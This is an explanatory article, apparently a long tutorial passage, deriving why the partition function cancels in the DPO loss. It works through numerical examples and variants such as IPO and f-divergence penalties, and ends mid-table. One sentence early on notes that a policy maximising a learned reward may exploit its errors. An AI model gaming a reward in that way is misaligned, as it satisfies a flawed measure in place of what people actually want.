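# Why direct preference optimisation can eliminate the partition function, and when that elimination is valid

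## Rewards, preferences and the sum that cannot be computed

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a replacement for a longer procedure, which first trains a second model to score responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO can omit the scoring model because a term in the underlying theory cancels. Nobody can compute this term, the partition function, for a real language model, but it drops out when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt.

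DPO is still in use. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the 2025 models trained with DPO or a close variant, though he considers it a way to get a solid model, not the best one. Researchers have also based many new losses (the quantities that training tries to minimise) on DPO. The algebra does not work for all of them, and to see why, we need the objective it starts from.

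### Reward, and a penalty for moving away

A language model receives a prompt x and produces a response y one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Viewed as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, the model is called a *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. Here the action is an entire response, and the reward r(x, y) is a number that measures how good response y is for prompt x. In some settings a program supplies the reward. *Beyond Normalization* (2026), for instance, studies tasks with checkable answers and uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for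 a wrong one. In most of what follows, the reward has to come from human judgement.

Maximising expected reward alone is a bad aim for two reasons. A reward learned from data contains errors, and a policy trained only to maximise it may exploit them, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe a second problem that would remain even if the reward were perfect. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or on the few that tie for best. Better exploration does not prevent this collapse, because the collapsed policy is the optimum of the objective. In practice, the collapse appears as repetitive and less fluent text, and Korbak and colleagues cite cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

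The usual remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from a fixed model, the *reference model* π_ref. This is normally the language model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, that is, after training on examples of good responses. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The KL divergence is the average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response to which the reference model gives zero probability. It is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although people in the field often call it "KL distance", because swapping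 the two distributions generally changes its value. The definition of the problem therefore specifies the order, with the policy first.

The full objective for one prompt is then expected reward minus β times the divergence:

Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Training averages this over a collection of prompts. The positive number β sets how much extra reward a given departure from the reference model must bring to be worthwhile, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

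According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is still accurate and preserves some variety. In the paper's style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because the human judges rated only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. This kind of penalty remains the most popular way of restraining the policy in 2026, according to the RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

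### From choices to rewards

People are poor at giving rewards as numbers. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that their judges could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. So they showed people four responses and asked them to pick the best. It is now common to show two. A *preference dataset* in this format is a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the response the judge chose and the one they rejected.

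Such choices are noisy. When the members of Ziegler's team labelled four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing. A model of the data therefore has to give probabilities of choices. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that each response has a reward and that the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

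P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Because the probability depends only on the lead, adding ten points to both rewards changes no prediction, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of the rewards for a prompt.

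The model is a fairly strong assumption about people. It places all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent a population in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. DPO inherits this assumption from the procedure it replaced.

That older pipeline fitted a reward model to the comparisons by maximising the probability of the recorded choices. It then used reinforcement learning, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to increase the KL-penalised objective, with the fitted reward in place of r.

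### The best policy has a formula

In principle the second stage of that pipeline is unnecessary, because the objective has an exact solution. The best policy is

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The proof is short and belongs with the derivation of the DPO loss. The formula multiplies the response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, in which the reference model is the prior, the exponential factor is the evidence, and π∗ is the posterior. Because the formula multiplies by the reference probability, a response that has zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability however high its reward.

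The number that does the dividing is the *partition function*,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where the sum runs over every possible response to the prompt. It depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward function and β. It does not depend on any particular response, since the sum has already gone through all of them, and it does not depend on the policy in training. These are separate facts, and a derivation that needs one of them cannot borrow the other.

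How many terms does the sum have? Take responses of exactly 100 tokens, a short paragraph, and a vocabulary of 50,000. (GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues trained, has 50,257 tokens.) There are 50,000 possibilities for the first token, 50,000 for the second, and so on, which makes

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹

sequences. A machine that evaluated 10¹⁸ of them every second for ten billion years would get through roughly 3 × 10³⁵. And this is one prompt and one length of response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the formula as an idealised calculation that explains the form of the objective, and not as an instruction to enumerate responses.

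Although Z(x) has too many terms to add up directly, it can be estimated by sampling, because it is the mean of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference model. One could draw a few thousand responses, score them and average exp(r/β). Rafailov and colleagues say only that Z is "expensive to estimate", not that estimating it is impossible, and the amount of computation needed depends heavily on β.

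Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a standard normal distribution. With β = 1, fewer than 200 samples are enough to estimate Z with a typical error of 10 per cent. With β = 0.1, estimating Z this way is impractical. Z is now the average of exp(10r), and nearly all of it comes from responses with rewards around 10, ten standard deviations above the mean. The reference model produces a reward that high about once in 10²³ attempts, so any sample of realistic size misses the responses that make up most of the sum. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, say that a reasonable signal-to-noise ratio requires about 10⁴⁰ samples. (The textbook variance formula gives about 10⁴³ if the typical error is to be no larger than Z itself, so their figure is, if anything, low.) Real rewards are not exactly normal, but Matrenok and colleagues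 report that theirs also had a long upper tail, which is what makes Z hard to estimate.

Ziegler and colleagues met the same limit in practice. To measure how far their trained policies fell short of the best possible policy, π∗, they approximated π∗ for a known reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). This worked while π∗ stayed near the reference model, but larger divergences required too many samples to be practical.

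Computing Z also requires the reward of each response, and DPO has no separate reward model to supply it. Better sampling would not remove this obstacle.

### Three responses instead of 10⁴⁶⁹

In a simple example, a prompt has exactly three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model. With β = 1, rewards of r = 0, 0.693 and 1.386 give exp(r) values of 1, 2 and 4. C has the highest reward, but the reference model produces it least often.

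| Response | Reference probability | exp(r) | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.263 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.421 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 1.9 | 1 |

The partition function Z is the sum of the products, 1.9, and dividing each product by Z gives the best policy. The probability of C has roughly doubled and that of A has roughly halved. B's probability has hardly changed, although its reward is well above A's, because its factor of 2 is only slightly larger than Z. A response gains probability when its factor exceeds Z, which is the average factor.

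This policy scores higher than the obvious alternatives. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives an expected reward of 0.485 with no penalty. Always answering C gives a reward of 1.386, but the divergence is log(1/0.2) = 1.609, so the objective is −0.223, which is worse than no training. The best policy has an expected reward of 0.803 and a penalty of 0.161, so its objective is 0.642. A smaller β makes the best policy favour C more strongly. The probability of C rises to 0.653 at β = 0.5 and to more than 99 per cent at the common setting of 0.1.

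Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same rewards also imply that people prefer C to B with probability 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds, B to A with probability two thirds, and C to A with probability four fifths.

With three responses, we can check a suspected mistake in a derivation by putting Z = 1.9 back in. We can't do this with a real language model because Z cannot be computed. If a new loss wrongly omits the partition function, the program still runs and the loss still goes down, so the error has to be found on paper, by checking whether the derivation justifies removing Z.

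## Deriving the DPO loss step by step

Rafailov and colleagues start from the KL-penalised objective and derive a loss that contains neither a reward model nor the partition function Z. Most of their steps are exact identities, and Z drops out in a single step. The last step, which replaces the optimal policy with the model being trained, is a statistical estimate and needs separate justification.

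### The objective as a divergence from the best policy

Fix a prompt x. The reward and the penalty are both averages over responses drawn from the policy, so one average, written E_π, can hold them both:

E_π[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Dividing by −β turns the search for a maximum into a search for the minimum of

E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ] = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ].

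The right-hand side resembles a KL divergence between the policy and the reference model reweighted by reward. It is not one yet, because the reweighted probabilities in the denominator do not add up to one. (For the responses A, B and C they add up to 1.9.) Lambert writes out the remedy, which is to add and subtract log Z(x). One copy goes into the denominator and turns it into the proper distribution π∗, and the other stays outside:

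E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π∗(y|x) ) ] − log Z(x) = KL(π ‖ π∗) − log Z(x).

Multiplying by −β again gives the original objective in a new form:

objective = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π∗).

The first term is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one with the smallest divergence from π∗. Gibbs' inequality states that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It follows from the fact that log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, since

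−KL(π ‖ π∗) = E_π[ log(π∗/π) ] ≤ E_π[ π∗/π − 1 ] ≤ 0.

The unique optimum is therefore π∗ itself, which proves the formula for the best policy.

The identity also gives the best attainable value, β log Z(x), and how far every other policy falls short of it. In the three-response example, the best value is log 1.9 = 0.642. The untrained reference model falls short by 0.157, which is its divergence from π∗.

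This proof uses both properties of Z. Z is the same for every response, so averaging log Z over responses gives log Z. Because Z also does not depend on the policy being trained, we can ignore log Z when finding the best policy. Z has not cancelled yet, though, since π∗ still contains it.

The proof also assumes that the search covers every possible distribution over responses. Rafailov and colleagues state this condition in their appendix ("a general non-parametric policy class"), and it matters when a neural network replaces π∗.

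### Solving for the reward

The formula for π∗ gives the best policy for a known reward. DPO uses it in the opposite direction, to find the reward for which a known policy is best. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π∗(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x),

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the *log-ratio*. It is positive for responses that the best policy produces more often than the reference model, and negative for those it produces less often. For the three-response example:

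| Response | Log-ratio | β log Z | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.642 | 0.642 | 0 |
| B | 0.051 | 0.642 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.744 | 0.642 | 1.386 |

Given both π∗ and π_ref, this equation leaves only one unknown per prompt, Z, instead of one per response. It does not yet let anyone calculate a reward from a policy, because Z is a sum over the rewards of all responses.

The missing number varies from prompt to prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the "prompt" is an engine's mileage, low or high, and the "response" is to keep or replace the engine. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the log-ratio is 0.7609 below the true reward when mileage is low and 0.1008 above it when mileage is high. The shift is the same for both actions at a given mileage level, so the log-ratios give the correct reward difference between keeping and replacing. But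 the shifts at the two levels differ by about 0.86, so ranking all four cases by log-ratio might give the wrong order.

### The line where Z disappears

Now take two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt and subtract their rewards:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

= [ β log( π∗(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) + β log Z(x) ] − [ β log( π∗(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) + β log Z(x) ]

= β log( π∗(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π∗(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ).

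Z cancels between the second and third lines because both brackets contain the same term, β log Z(x). The term is the same because the brackets share a prompt, reference model, reward function and β, and Z does not depend on the response. The cancellation does not rely on Z being independent of the policy, and it is exact for any positive value of Z. For C and B the result is 0.744 − 0.051 = 0.693, the true difference in reward.

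The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but this difference, so the probability of a preference becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π∗(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π∗(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

Lambert also shows the cancellation in the fraction form of the model, where every exponential in the numerator and the denominator has the same factor, exp(β log Z(x)) = Z(x)^β, and dividing removes it. We can check the result using only the policies' probabilities. The best policy multiplies the probability of C by 2.105 and that of B by 1.053. The first factor is twice the second, so people prefer C to B with probability 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, as before.

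Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt removes any term that depends only on the prompt, even an incorrect one. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) write β log Z(x) as a value V(x). They correctly give the reward as the log-ratio plus V in the main text, but as the log-ratio minus V in the appendix that explains the cancellation. Their pairwise formula is still correct because V cancels with either sign. A correct pairwise loss therefore doesn't confirm the reward expression used to derive it, and anyone who reuses that expression for single responses should check it first.

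### Does the substitution need a good reference model?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the substitution into the Bradley–Terry model is valid only under an unstated assumption, that π∗ gives the response people prefer a higher probability than the other one. They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if this assumption holds for every pair in the data.

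Their condition can fail. If A, B and C keep the same rewards but their reference probabilities become 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, Z is 1.3 and the best policy's probabilities are 0.615, 0.231 and 0.154. This policy produces A four times as often as C, although people prefer C to A four times out of five. The log-ratios are −0.262 for A and 1.124 for C. They differ by 1.386, and σ(1.386) = 0.8, which is the correct preference probability, so the identity still holds when the condition fails.

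I think the argument goes wrong where it moves from a relative statement to an absolute one.

When the preferred response has the higher reward, the formula implies that π∗ favours it more strongly than the reference model does. π∗ may still give it less probability than the other response, and no step of the derivation assumes otherwise. Yang and colleagues are right that a policy can achieve a low DPO loss while giving more probability to the response people like less. As they acknowledge, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective can do this too, because the objective penalises departures from a poor reference model.

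### From an identity to a loss

So far the formulas contain π∗, which nobody has. The last step replaces it with the model in training, π_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and chooses θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write y_w for the response the judge chose and y_l for the one they rejected. Maximising a probability is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, so the loss is

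L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ],

where E is now the average over the preference dataset.

This is the loss that the older pipeline used to fit its reward model, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) replacing the score from a separate network. No reinforcement learning is needed afterwards, because π_θ is already the best policy for this reward. Substituting the reward for r in the formula for the best policy turns exp(r/β) into π_θ/π_ref, and multiplying by π_ref gives π_θ, which already sums to one.

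Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the model in training and two from the reference model. Computing them involves normalising over the vocabulary at every token, but this is a sum of only tens of thousands of terms, which a language model computes anyway. The reference model never changes, so one can compute its two values in advance. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half. When training starts from the reference model, both log-ratios are initially zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.693, which is a convenient check on an implementation.

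Does minimising this loss lead to π∗? Suppose that people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability p, and let m be the difference between the two log-ratios. The expected loss on this pair is

−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m),

which is smallest when σ(m) = p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p is σ of the true reward difference, so the best m is that same difference. If people choose C over B two thirds of the time, the loss is lowest at m = 0.693. With enough comparisons to link all the responses to a prompt, and a policy that can match every difference, the minimum is π∗. This holds whether or not Yang and colleagues' condition is satisfied. A dataset with only one recorded choice per pair behaves differently, but that is a problem of finite data and has nothing to do with Z.

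The requirement that the policy can match every difference relies on the earlier assumption that the search covers all distributions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so it cannot represent every distribution. They prove that DPO then finds the closest reward the model can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of responses occurs in the data.

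In their example, three responses D, E and F have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives D, E and F probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between D and F. D's reward is 1 higher than F's, so DPO sets βθ close to 1. But raising θ also lowers E's probability, and β times E's log-ratio ends up about 2 below the same quantity for D, even though E's true reward is 1 higher. The fitted model predicts that people prefer E to D about 12 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 73 per cent, and the policy's expected reward is lower than the reference model's. Maximising the KL-penalised reward within the same one-parameter family would have moved θ in the opposite direction.

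Z cancels exactly in this example for every value of θ. The failure occurs because no single value of θ reproduces all the reward differences. Gopalan and colleagues therefore identify a limit on the claim that DPO is equivalent to the older pipeline, but their result does not affect the cancellation.

### Rankings of several responses

A judge may also rank a whole list of responses. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to this case. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best response on the list, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each stage the probability of picking a response is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the responses still available. For the ranking C, B, A this gives

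4/(4 + 2 + 1) · 2/(2 + 1) = 8/21 ≈ 0.381.

Now replace the rewards with log-ratios. The exponentials become 2.105, 1.053 and 0.526, which are 4, 2 and 1 divided by 1.9. Every term in both fractions has shrunk by the same factor, so the probability is still 8/21. In general, if s_k is the log-ratio of the response in position k, the probability of the ranking y₁, …, y_K is

Π_k [ exp(s_k) / ( exp(s_k) + exp(s_{k+1}) + … + exp(s_K) ) ],

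and the loss is the negative logarithm of this product, with π_θ in place of π∗. The factor Z(x)^β cancels at each stage separately. The sums that remain are easy to compute because they include only the K responses on the judge's list. With two responses the formula reduces to the DPO loss. If the judge only picks the best of four, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the likelihood consists of the first fraction alone, and Z cancels there too.

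### Does the log-ratio exclude any rewards?

DPO assumes that the reward has the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Taken literally, this excludes most reward functions, including the one in our example. For the rewards 0, 0.693 and 1.386 to have this form with β = 1, the policy would need probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.9 instead of 1. A reward that is positive for every response can't have this form either, because the policy would have to give every response more probability than the reference model does.

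Rafailov and colleagues show that the excluded rewards are redundant. They call two reward functions *equivalent* if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x) (Definition 1). f(x) may vary between prompts but must be the same for all responses to one prompt. Two lemmas justify this definition.

By Lemma 1, equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every exponential in the Plackett–Luce formula, and hence in Bradley–Terry, by exp(f(x)), which cancels from the numerator and denominator.

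By Lemma 2, equivalent rewards have the same best policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both π_ref · exp(r/β) for every response and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so their quotient does not change. If we add 10 to the rewards of A, B and C, Z rises from 1.9 to about 42,000 and the best policy remains 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421.

The converses are also true when the reference model gives every response positive probability. Rewards that produce the same Bradley–Terry probabilities for all pairs have the same differences between responses, so they are equivalent. Rewards with the same best policy have the same log-ratios, so by the inversion formula they can differ only in β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. Complete knowledge of people's preferences therefore determines one equivalence class of rewards, and therefore one best policy, even though it doesn't determine the level of the rewards.

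Theorem 1 states that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). The main text promises this "under mild assumptions", and the appendix specifies them: π_ref(y|x) > 0 for every prompt and response, and β > 0. The proof takes any reward r, finds its best policy π_r, and defines

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

Since Z(x) depends only on the prompt, r′ is equivalent to r. The inversion formula gives r′ = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which is the required form. In the example, subtracting 0.642 from 0, 0.693 and 1.386 gives the log-ratios −0.642, 0.051 and 0.744.

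The formulas require both assumptions. The log-ratio is undefined for a response with zero probability under the reference model, and the exponent r/β is undefined when β = 0. In the theorem, "some model π" can be any probability distribution, including one that a particular neural network cannot represent, so the theorem does not conflict with the example of D, E and F.

The appendix goes on to prove that each class contains only one such reward. Suppose that two equivalent rewards, differing by f(x), are the log-ratios of policies π and π′. Then

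π′(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β)

for every response. Summing over all responses gives 1 on the left and exp(f(x)/β) on the right, so f(x) = 0 and the two rewards are the same.

The uniqueness comes entirely from probabilities adding up to one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) shows this by repeating both proofs for an objective that rewards the policy for being random instead of penalising it for departing from the reference model π_ref. The reward is then α log π(y|x) plus a function of the prompt, where α is the strength of the randomness term. With α = 1, the best policy for A, B and C changes to 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, but the difference between the logarithms for C and B is still 0.693.

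### "Z cancels" and "Z equals 1"

Two statements about the partition function in DPO are both correct, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. One is that Z cancels when we compare responses to the same prompt. The other is that the log-ratio, treated as a reward, has a partition function equal to 1. The second follows directly from the definition:

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1.

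The cancellation does not depend on this. The true rewards in the example have Z = 1.9, and their difference is correct without any adjustment. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the implicit reward as the log-ratio plus an unspecified offset that depends only on the prompt. The offset does not need a value because it cancels in the loss.

Setting Z to 1 selects one reward from an equivalence class. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model usually requires such a choice, because the data don't determine the rewards' overall level. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work on reward models fixed the level by making the average reward zero. For A, B and C, an average of zero under the reference model gives rewards of −0.485, 0.208 and 0.901, while the log-ratio gives −0.642, 0.051 and 0.744. The differences between the rewards are the same in both sets.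 The log-ratio has the advantage that its best policy is known without further calculation.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the partition function Z as an offset and observes that rewards correspond directly to log-likelihood ratios only when Z = 1. This applies to the level of a reward, but DPO uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the offset cancels. Z = 1 is also not a measure of how well training has gone, because it holds whenever the reward is defined as a policy's log-ratio, even for an untrained model whose log-ratios are all zero.

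The distinction matters when a method uses a reward on its own. Suppose a developer wants to accept any response whose true reward exceeds 0.5. B qualifies with a reward of 0.693, but its log-ratio is only 0.051, so a developer who applied the threshold to the log-ratio would reject it. To correct the error, they would have to add back β log Z(x), which pairwise training never had to compute.

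## What the cancellation requires of the penalty, the weights and the preference model

The DPO derivation combines the Bradley–Terry model, a KL penalty, a single β and a reference model that gives every response some probability. Later papers often change one of these and still claim that the partition function cancels, but whether it does depends on the change.

The cancellation holds at every stage of training, even before the policy converges. π_θ is always the exact optimum for one reward, its own log-ratio, so the constant is the same for any two responses to a prompt. *f-PO* (2024) objects that the derivation assumes an optimal policy, which a model early in training is not, but convergence affects only how well that reward fits people's choices.

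### Only differences in reward may count

Z cancels in any preference model of the form P = F(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), because it adds the same term to both rewards and the subtraction removes it. The logistic function is one choice of F. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives it from a judge who perceives each reward with a random error that follows a Gumbel distribution, then picks the response that seems better. Normally distributed errors would give a different F, but Z would still cancel. If the errors grew with the size of the reward, Z would not cancel, because the probability would depend on the rewards themselves and not only on their difference.

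Wang and colleagues also give the Bradley–Terry model in an older form, in which each response has a positive strength and wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). With p = exp(r) this is the familiar model. Suppose instead that a derivation uses the reward itself as the strength. Writing s for the log-ratio, so that r = s + β log Z(x), the probability becomes

r₁/(r₁ + r₂) = (s₁ + β log Z(x)) / (s₁ + s₂ + 2β log Z(x)),

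and nothing cancels. For C against B, the rewards 1.386 and 0.693 give two thirds, while the log-ratios 0.744 and 0.051 give 0.936. For C against A, the log-ratios give 7.26, which is not a probability at all.

A more likely mistake is to replace rewards with log-ratios when judges may reject both responses. If "neither" has a fixed reward of 0, the chance of choosing C over B and "neither" is 4/(4 + 2 + 1), or 0.571. Using log-ratios gives 0.506, because Z divides the terms for C and B but not the 1. Adding 10 to the reward of every response reveals the problem in both models, because their predicted probabilities change.

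Passing this test does not determine which policy the loss will produce. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) considers judges for whom each response's strength is its probability under some implicit distribution. The reward is then the logarithm of that probability, and Z cancels, but DPO does not recover the judges' distribution. It multiplies the initial model by that distribution raised to the power 1/β. If the judges' distribution is 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 for A, B and C, DPO with β = 1 ends at 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421, the same best policy as before.

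The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because no set of rewards has the differences they require. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with predictors that can assign any number to a prompt and an ordered pair of responses, while DPO can assign only a difference of two scores. If each of the three preferences holds four times out of five, the log-odds around the circle add up to 4.16, but differences of scores around a circle must add up to zero. DPO will therefore fit these data badly, and restoring the partition function Z would not improve the fit.

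### IPO: a squared loss on the same difference

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. They start from a general objective that applies a non-decreasing function Ψ to the preference probabilities and subtracts the KL penalty. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that taking Ψ to be the log-odds gives DPO under the Bradley–Terry model, while the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, gives IPO and needs no Bradley–Terry assumption.

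With the identity, the reward is a response's average chance of winning against an opponent y′ from a fixed policy μ:

w(x, y) = E_{y′∼μ}[ P(y preferred to y′ | x) ].

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states the objective in this form, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the reference model as μ. The objective is still an expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, so the formula for the best policy applies with w in place of r. The partition function has a new value, but it is still the same for every response. Subtracting gives an identity that *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also writes out:

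w(x, y₁) − w(x, y₂) = β log( π∗(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π∗(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ).

When opponents are drawn from the reference model, the average win probabilities of A, B and C are 0.39, 0.55 and 0.70. With β = 1, the partition function is 1.66, and the log-ratios of C and B differ by 0.15, which equals the difference between their average win probabilities, as the identity requires.

A dataset records choices, not win probabilities, so IPO fits the difference to a constant. Up to a constant factor, its loss is

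E[ ( s_w − s_l − ½ )² ],

where s_w and s_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses under π_θ. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) concludes that IPO sets the same target of ½ for every pair, while DPO tries to match the true reward difference. That is right for a single recorded choice. When judges disagree, some copies of the pair pull the difference towards ½ and others towards −½, and the best value for a pair that y₁ wins with probability p is p − ½. For C and B alone this is 0.167. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, fitting all the pairs together gives 0.15, the difference in average win probability.

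If a pair has only one recorded choice, the DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows, but the IPO loss starts to rise once the difference passes ½, because it is a squared error. If a policy's log-probabilities are linear in some features apart from a normalising constant, that constant also cancels, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO then becomes ordinary linear regression. IPO can still fail when the model class is limited. When Gopalan and colleagues put 50 of 60 comparisons on one pair in their three-response example, IPO reversed the order of the responses, as DPO did.

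### Penalties other than the KL divergence

The KL divergence belongs to a family called *f-divergences*. Each member has the form

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL penalty used so far. Wang and colleagues ask whether DPO works with other choices. Their first attempt writes the best policy as π_ref times the inverse of f′ at r/β, all divided by Z(x). Solving for the reward leaves Z trapped inside the derivative:

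r(x, y) = β f′( Z(x) · π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

For the KL penalty, f′(u) = log u + 1, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum in which log Z is a separate term. No other penalty has this property. Dividing by Z gives the true optimum only for KL. For other penalties, the resulting probabilities add up to one but do not maximise the objective.

The correct derivation builds the constraints into the maximisation. Probabilities must add up to one, which requires a multiplier λ(x) for the prompt, and none may be negative, which requires a multiplier α(y) ≥ 0 for each response. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

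r(x, y) − β f′( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − λ(x) + α(y) = 0,

and therefore

r(x, y) = β f′( π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ(x) − α(y).

λ(x) is a separate term that cancels in any difference between two responses to the same prompt. For the KL penalty, it equals β log Z(x) − β. But α(y) varies between responses, so it may not cancel. An optimality condition requires α(y) · π∗(y|x) = 0, so α(y) is zero whenever the best policy gives the response positive probability. When the best policy gives a response zero probability, α(y) can be positive and remain in the difference.

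Theorem 1 in *Beyond Reverse KL* therefore requires a reference model that gives every response positive probability and an invertible f′ that is undefined at zero. For the standard penalties that meet this condition, f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. Reducing a response's probability to zero would then raise the penalty infinitely fast near zero, so the optimal policy gives every response positive probability.

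Two of the alternatives that pass are forward KL, which puts the reference model first in the divergence, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The table gives the best policy for A, B and C under five penalties with β = 0.25. (The same β does not mean the same strictness under different penalties.)

| Penalty | f′(u) | As u → 0 | Best policy for A, B, C |
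|---|---|---|---|
| KL | log u + 1 | −∞ | 0.009, 0.085, 0.906 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | −∞ | 0.086, 0.099, 0.814 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | 0.002, 0.016, 0.982 |
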